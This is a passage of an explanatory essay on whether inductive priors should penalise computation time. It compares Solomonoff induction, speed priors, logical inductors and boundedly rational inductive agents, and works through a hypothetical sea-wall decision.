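But the trader can reinvest only after each bet pays out. If the nth sentence has no proof until day 2^n, a trader that bets on day 4 has to wait until day 16 to bet again, then until day 65,536, then until day 2^65,536. Kosoy's bound still limits the number of mistakes this trader can find, but most of them would occur too late to fall within any human timescale. The critic's worry is therefore most serious for slow computations, where a logical inductor was supposed to have the advantage over a speed prior.

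Kosoy's bound also depends on the weights. She proposed ordering traders by the length of their programs, as Solomonoff does with hypotheses, since simple patterns are more likely to matter. The critic replied that good performance would then really come from a good ordering, and the two largely agreed in the end. I lean toward the critic's side on the criterion, because prices can be bad on any finite number of days and still satisfy it.

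Kosoy did not know whether a different universal machine, which would reorder the traders, would lead to similar prices. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory also gives no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded computation can do, and no usable estimate of how much computation a particular task needs.

### Learning from rewards instead of proofs

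*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies logical induction's idea of competing hypotheses to decisions. In each round, an agent chooses from a finite set of options and receives a reward between 0 and 1, which it has estimated in advance. A hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent considers only hypotheses from a chosen class, such as those that take at most about g(t) steps in round t.

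A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average. And if a hypothesis infinitely often promises more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have good evidence against it from rounds in which it followed the hypothesis's recommendation. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of rewards minus promises over those rounds, must fall without limit.

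Suppose that in each round the agent can take either a known amount x or a bet that pays 1 if a very distant binary digit of π is 1, and otherwise 0. A hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises 0.7 will have a record of about −20 after 100 tests and −200 after 1,000, so the agent can reject it. If the hypothesis promises 0.49 instead, its record will be about +10 after 1,000 tests, and the agent can't keep rejecting it. The agent also can't keep rejecting a hypothesis that recommends x and promises exactly x. Its estimates must therefore approach at least the larger of 0.5 and x. If the digits look random to the agent, it can earn that much on average only by taking the bet when x is below 0.5 and the known amount when x is above 0.5.

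The theory also covers choices whose payoffs depend on a prediction of the agent. Suppose option A pays 0.5, and option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this round, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all logical facts would know its own choice. Whichever option it knew it would choose, the other would pay more, so choosing the better option would contradict its knowledge. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to choose A almost always, because the hypothesis that recommends A and predicts a payoff of 0.5 is right every time.

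Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the agent's action and keeps the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance so it can eventually afford another test. Each hypothesis's allowance must add up to infinity over time, while the average combined allowance paid to all hypotheses per round must tend to zero.

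In their example, hypothesis i receives an allowance of 1/(n·i^2) in round n. This keeps the average overestimate below 0.00003 after a million rounds, but by then hypothesis 100 has received only about 0.0014. If its rivals keep bidding just under 0.5, it needs about 10^2171 rounds to save enough to outbid them. An allowance of 1/(√n·i^2) would reduce the wait to about six million rounds, but the average overestimate could be up to 0.0013 by then. The guarantees hold for both allowances, so the dispute about convergence rates applies to this theory as well.

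The agent's running time is easier to state than a logical inductor's. If each hypothesis takes at most about g(t) steps, the agent can run in about g(t)·q(t) steps, where q can be any suitable function that grows without limit, however slowly. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, except in trivial cases, the agent can't run in g(t) steps.

On the slow law, this agent does not have to wait, because its reward arrives in the same round. But a hypothesis that needs 2^n steps to predict digit n is outside any polynomial-time class, so the agent treats the digits as random unless they have a simpler pattern.

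On the sequence of even and odd digits, a hypothesis can stay out of the odd rounds by promising 0, just as a trader can decline to bet. But the protection is weaker than in a market. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each correct guess, and a misleading hypothesis predicts every odd digit correctly but promises only 0.6 there. It outbids a coin-flip hypothesis that promises 0.5, and profits by 0.4 each time. After three odd digits it has earned enough to promise 1 on an even digit and recommend the wrong guess. The agent's average estimate is still no higher than its average reward, so both conditions can hold while the agent gets every third even digit wrong. A hypothesis that makes the same odd guesses but promises 0.99 would remove nearly all this profit. As with M, the agent is safe if its class contains such corrected versions.

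The agent also lacks a logical inductor's probabilities for sentences in general. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their conditions could make the agent's estimates logically consistent with each other.

### Charges, guarantees and running costs

| Method | What it charges for or limits | What it guarantees | What it costs to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | Program length | Total extra loss below a constant for every computable source | Not computable |
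| S_Kt | Length plus the logarithm of running time | Extra loss of order log(n) for polynomial-time sources, including random ones | Doubly exponential time with the known method |
| S_Fast | Twice the length plus the logarithm of running time | Extra loss of order log(n) for deterministic polynomial-time sources | Exponential time in general, polynomial time if a fast program prints the data |
| Logical inductor | Traders' time to write down a strategy, with no charge for slow hypotheses | No polynomial-time trader makes unlimited profit at limited risk, and the limiting prices dominate M | More than polynomial time, with no stated upper limit for the known algorithm |
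| Boundedly rational inductive agent | Hypotheses' time to make a recommendation and a promise | Long-run average reward at least as high as any efficiently identifiable option guarantees | Slightly more time than the hypotheses it considers |

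## Whether a person's prior should penalise running time

In August 2025, two readers of the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether running time belongs in a prior. In *Leon Lang's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts, Lang (2022) praised Solomonoff induction as a precise and provably good predictor and asked what more anyone could want. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel replied that it mainly leaves out computation, and that one can simply include "a reasonable time-penalty". Gietelink Oldenziel expected most of the results to mostly survive this change, and the method to become a bit more like a logical inductor.

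Joern Stoehler answered that anyone who wants a logical inductor should just use one. He suspected that his own prior has no time penalty, and he took his prior to be typical of people. He considered quantum mechanics a likely hypothesis even if simulating it takes more than polynomial time. Running time didn't seem related to what he paid attention to when judging which laws of physics are plausible. He thought many other proposed additions to a simplicity prior fail similar tests.

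Stoehler's reply reports one person's introspection, which is weak evidence about people in general. Even if people don't now penalise running time, they might do better if they did. The rules of probability don't settle the matter either. On the view that Sterkenburg traces to Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage, rationality requires coherent degrees of belief and proper updating on evidence, but it doesn't determine the prior. The prior expresses a person's assumptions about the world, so a time penalty is reasonable for someone who has grounds to assume that the world's laws take little computation.

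### A programmer with limited resources

Schmidhuber justifies his penalty by the limited resources of "whoever calculated our universe", who may have been looking for something else. If something computes many universes with limited resources, it more often finishes the ones that are quick to compute, so we should expect to live in one of those.

Limited resources alone don't imply a penalty of 1/t. Suppose the programmer can run each universe for up to 2^500 steps. A universe that takes 2^400 steps and one that takes 2^40 both fit within that limit, so the limit is no reason to prefer the faster one. The 1/t penalty comes from a particular guess about an unknown limit, in which each doubling is half as probable as the one before. Someone could instead consider every power of two from 2^1 to 2^1000 equally likely to be the limit. The slow universe would then fit with a probability of 60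 per cent and the fast one with a probability of 96 per cent, giving odds of 1.6 to 1, compared with 2^360 to 1 under the 1/t rule. We can't easily decide between these guesses by observation because, as Schmidhuber notes, each moment of our universe may take many steps of the underlying computation.

The programmer is also only a hypothesis. Someone who gives it a probability of 90 per cent would mix S_Kt with weight 0.9 and M with weight 0.1. The mixture gives every program at least a tenth of its full weight of 2^(-|p|), however slow it is, and gives no program more than its full weight. Running time can therefore change the odds between two theories by at most a factor of 10, or 3.3 bits. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the maximum is a factor of 1,000, or about 10 bits. A penalty of hundreds of bits requires near certainty that a programmer exists and that its budget follows the 1/t rule.

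### Laws that have been cheap to compute

The inductive argument for penalising running time is that successful scientific laws have mostly been efficient to compute. In *Efficient Induction*, Christiano finds it obvious that the universe is efficiently computable, but distrusts the feeling because it comes from his own brain. The only support he can offer for penalising complexity is that it has worked well so far for screening out physical theories.

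The record of confirmed laws is biased towards those that are quick to compute, because scientists can hardly confirm a law whose predictions they can't calculate. Suppose half of nature's regularities are quick to compute and half are slow. If scientists can confirm 90 per cent of the quick ones but only 1 per cent of the slow ones, about 99 per cent of the confirmed laws will be quick to compute.

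The record also suggests that physics requires little computation for each small region and each short moment, at least on a quantum machine. This is a narrower claim than the one speed priors express, because they penalise total computation. A large or old universe takes more steps in total, but a low requirement per region and moment is no evidence against such a universe.

Even if the inductive argument is right, M can benefit from it without the penalty. M always gives data at least as much probability as S_Kt does, so its total logarithmic loss is never larger, even in a world where every law is fast. Rescaling the forecasts of S_Kt to add up to one could improve on M by at most a constant number of bits. In a world with slow laws, the loss of S_Kt may exceed that of M by an amount that grows without limit, so leaving out the penalty is safer for someone who could use either prior. Nobody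 can use M, and a person who gives it up because of the computation it requires is responding to a practical limit on reasoning.

### Theories too slow to use

One practical reason to ignore uncomputable hypotheses is that nobody could draw predictions from them, and Christiano also considers that the same reasoning would discard computable hypotheses that take too long to run. He is unhappy with this rule, which would keep every hypothesis below some limit on running time and drop the rest, in effect capping the size of the universe. He knows of no similar justification for a gradual penalty.

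An intractable theory can still guide action, because many of its consequences may be easy to derive even when a full simulation is hopeless. A patent examiner can reject a perpetual motion machine without simulating its gears, because conservation of energy follows from the general form of the physical laws. Engineers routinely use such shortcuts.

A theory that gives no usable predictions can also affect what a person should do. Suppose someone thinks a slow theory is 90 per cent likely and a fast rival 10 per cent likely, but can calculate only with the rival. They should be wary of relying on the rival's forecasts. If a time penalty raised the rival's probability to 99 per cent, they would rely heavily on those forecasts, although nothing they had observed made the rival more credible.

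A participant in the thread under Lang's post distinguishes realism, the view that a theory tells us what exists, from instrumentalism, the view that it only has to predict observations. This distinction explains some of the disagreement. An instrumentalist has little use for a theory that takes a million years to predict anything, but a realist can set it aside for practical purposes and still think it true.

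### Cost is not evidence of falsehood

An observation supports a theory if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. The fact that a calculation takes 2^80 steps can't count against a theory in this way, because this mathematical fact holds whether or not the theory is true. Running time can affect a theory's probability only through a further belief that connects the world's laws with how long they take to compute, such as a belief in Schmidhuber's programmer. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's quip that, as far as he knows, nature isn't hampered by the limits on computability that hamper statisticians.

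Discoveries in computing illustrate the difference. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published a fast method for calculating the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into its frequencies. For a million data points, the direct method takes about 10^12 steps and the fast one about 2 × 10^7, or about 50,000 times fewer. Someone who had estimated a theory's penalty from the direct method would now have to make the theory up to 50,000 times more probable, without any new observations. This is reasonable for someone who believes in the limited programmer, because the world has turned out to need less computation than it seemed to. Without that belief, it is hard to see why a new algorithm should make a law of nature more likely to be true, though it does make the law more useful.

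A theory also isn't a program, and it may have no definite running time. Kaarel, a participant in Lang's thread, argues that a scientific theory is more like a theory in logic. It introduces kinds of objects, questions about them, and relations between the answers. Newton's second law relates force, mass and acceleration, but doesn't include a procedure for printing observations. A speed prior deals with this by summing over all programs that print the data, giving the most weight to short, fast ones. But people who assess a theory seldom know its best program, so their estimate of the penalty depends on which algorithms they have heard of.

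A time penalty also makes the prior depend more on the choice of universal machine. Even the Solomonoff prior is relative to this choice, as Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, though different versions converge as data accumulate. There is also more than one way to penalise running time on a single machine. A commenter in *It's the program length that matters not it's time or memory performance* would divide the number of observer-moments (moments of some observer's experience) by the computing time. Quantum mechanics would then have no disadvantage, provided its many worlds contain correspondingly many observers. The commenter concedes that this rule heavily favours low-fidelity simulations. A crude simulation that contains the same observers but takes a billion times fewer steps would get a billion times the weight.

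### The strong force

Quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force that holds atomic nuclei together, illustrates how physicists treat a theory with intractable consequences. In 1973 David Gross, Frank Wilczek and David Politzer showed that in this theory the force between quarks weakens at very short distances. Physicists could therefore calculate what happens in high-energy collisions by starting from a simple approximation and adding ever smaller corrections. At the larger distances that matter inside a proton, the force is strong and the corrections don't shrink, so nobody could calculate even the proton's mass.

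Physicists accepted the theory anyway, because it correctly predicted the results of collisions. In 1979, experiments in Hamburg found collisions that produced three jets of particles, as the theory predicted. Gross, Wilczek and Politzer received the Nobel Prize in 2004. A group of physicists did not calculate the masses of the proton and similar particles to within a few per cent until 2008, when they divided space and time into a grid and used supercomputers.

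This history counts against a rule that rejects any theory people can't compute, but not against a logarithmic penalty, which is far milder. Suppose a calculation of the proton's mass takes 10^21 steps. A computer of 1973 that performed ten million steps per second would have needed about three million years, but the penalty is only 70 bits. A theory that predicted each recorded collision a hundredth of a bit better than its rivals would offset that penalty after 7,000 collisions. Someone with a speed prior could therefore have accepted quantum chromodynamics at about the same time as everyone else.

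Very dense matter, such as the core of a neutron star, is a better test. The grid method adds up many contributions, and in dense matter the positive and negative ones almost cancel, so the known general ways of calculating an accurate answer take exponentially long. A neutron star contains around 10^57 particles, so on an ordinary machine S_Kt would favour a program that applied the theory everywhere except inside neutron stars and used a quick formula there, even if the exception took thousands of bits to write. Physicists disagree about what form matter takes in these cores, but they generally assume that the same theory governs it. Their judgement here clearly differs from the speed prior and agrees with what Stoehler said about his own.

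### What thinking costs

No one disputes that running time matters when deciding how much to think. In 1967 Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, discussed a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

Suppose the bet is free, the prize for naming the digit is $10, and computing it costs $50. A guess is right one time in ten, so it is worth $1 on average. Computing the digit raises this to $10, a gain of $9, which doesn't cover the $50. With a prize of $1,000, the gain is $900 and the computation is worthwhile. The break-even prize is about $56. In all these cases, someone who hasn't computed the digit should give each possible value a probability of 10 per cent, because the cost of the computation affects only whether to carry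 it out.

The statistician I. J. Good made this a general principle, which he called type II rationality. He held that a rational person maximises expected gain after allowing for the time and effort that thinking takes. He also accepted that a probability can change through thinking alone, as when a chess player analyses a position further without receiving new information. A logical inductor is a later, mathematical model of beliefs that change in this way.

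Psychologists have tested whether people behave as Good recommended. Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and others call human thinking "resource-rational" if it makes the best use of limited time and mental effort. One of their examples is anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay too close to a first guess. In two experiments, they varied the penalties for time and error separately. People adjusted their first guess less when the penalty for time was higher, and more when the penalty for error was higher. This supports the idea that people stop thinking roughly when further thought is no longer worth the time and effort.

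These experiments concern how long people work on an answer. They don't test whether people consider a law of nature less likely to be true because its consequences take a long time to compute, so they don't directly support a speed prior as a model of human belief.

Human intuition may still combine how likely a hypothesis is with how long it takes to compute. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* suggests that when we have few observations, we should put more trust in the priors that evolution has given us, which may suit our world better than Solomonoff's. Evolution presumably favoured expectations that were quick to use as well as accurate. If so, an idea may feel implausible partly because it is hard to think with, and people who consult their intuitions, as Stoehler did, can't easily tell how much of that feeling reflects how likely the idea is to be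 true.

### Three questions about one theory

Running time affects the answers to three questions differently, so it helps to ask them separately: how probable a theory is, how soon to examine it, and how confident to be about consequences that nobody has worked out.

A person can assign a theory a probability by weighing its length against its rivals' and then updating on the evidence. Running time affects this probability only if the person believes something about the world that makes slow-to-compute laws unlikely, and only as strongly as they believe it.

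Deciding which theory to examine first requires knowing how long each takes to work through, as well as how probable each is. Suppose that theory A has a probability of 2/3 and takes 100 days to work through, while theory B has a probability of 1/3 and takes 10 days. Someone needs results from whichever theory is true, and will recognise the true theory once they have worked through it. Starting with A takes 100 days, plus another 10 in a third of cases, or about 103 on average. Starting with B takes 10 days, plus another 100 in two thirds of cases, or about 77 on average, so B should come first even though A is twice as likely to be true.

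In general, suppose theories A and B have probabilities a and b and take times c and d to try. Starting with A takes c + (1 − a)·d on average, and starting with B takes d + (1 − b)·c. The first is smaller exactly when a/c is greater than b/d, so the best order ranks theories by probability divided by time. If a theory has probability 2^(-|p|) and the time to try it is its running time t, this ratio is 2^(-|p|)/t, which is its weight under S_Kt. The formula S_Kt uses as a degree of belief is therefore the right one for deciding which theories to try first, as its origin in Levin's search suggests.

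When nobody has worked out whether a theory implies something, a person needs a probability that it does. They can estimate this from similar cases that people have already calculated, much as a logical inductor learns from sentences with known proofs. If the computation is long, the probability takes longer to get close to 0 or 1, but the theory itself is no less likely.

### Raising a sea wall

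A hypothetical town must decide whether to raise its sea wall. Two theories describe how storm waves build up along the coast. The slow theory is 300 bits long and takes 2^80 steps to reproduce the tide records, while the fast one is 304 bits long and takes 2^70. The records are four times as probable under the slow theory. On a computer that performs 10^18 steps per second, reproducing them takes 14 days with the slow theory and 20 minutes with the fast one. Predicting the next great storm takes about as long again with each theory.

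The town has already done the calculation with the fast theory, which predicts that the present wall will hold. It hasn't done the calculation with the slow theory, which predicted a flood in 3 of 10 similar towns. Raising the wall costs $1 million and prevents any flood, and a flood would cost $10 million.

Without a penalty for running time, the slow theory's four-bit advantage in length multiplies its odds by 16 and the evidence multiplies them by 4, so the odds are 64 to 1 in its favour. S_Kt adds a 10-bit penalty, which divides the odds by 1,024 and makes them 16 to 1 against it.

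| | No time penalty | With the penalty of S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the slow theory | 98.5% | 5.9% |
| Expected flood loss with the present wall | $2.95 million | $176,000 |
| Choice without further calculation | Raise the wall | Leave it |
| Value of the 14-day calculation | $700,000 | Nothing |

The last row compares the town's expected costs with and without the calculation. With no time penalty, the town would spend $1 million raising the wall if it skipped the calculation. If it does the calculation first, it spends $300,000 on average, because there is a 30 per cent chance that the slow theory predicts a flood and the wall has to be raised. Under S_Kt, even if the slow theory predicted a flood, the expected loss from leaving the wall as it is would be only $588,000. That is less than the cost of raising the wall, so the result couldn't change the decision.

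The penalty reverses the town's choice because one theory takes two weeks to run and the other takes 20 minutes, though neither running time has any evident connection with how waves behave. A resident who thinks it 90 per cent likely that Schmidhuber's programmer exists, and mixes the priors accordingly, still gets odds of at least 6.4 to 1 for the slow theory and an expected flood loss of at least $2.6 million. That resident would also raise the wall if no further calculation were possible.

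The town was right to try the fast theory first, because its probability divided by its running time is 16 times that of the slow theory. The mistake in S_Kt is to use this ratio as the odds that the fast theory is true. If computing time costs $1,000 an hour, the 14-day calculation costs about $336,000. That is less than the $700,000 it is worth, so the town should now pay for it. If the calculation took 56 days, it would cost about $1.3 million, and the town should raise the wall without it.

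The decision also depends on the estimate of 3 in 10. If the slow theory had predicted a flood in only 1 out of 20 similar towns, the expected loss with the present wall would be about $492,000, and the town should leave the wall as it is if it does no further calculation. The calculation would still be worth about $442,000, which is more than it costs.
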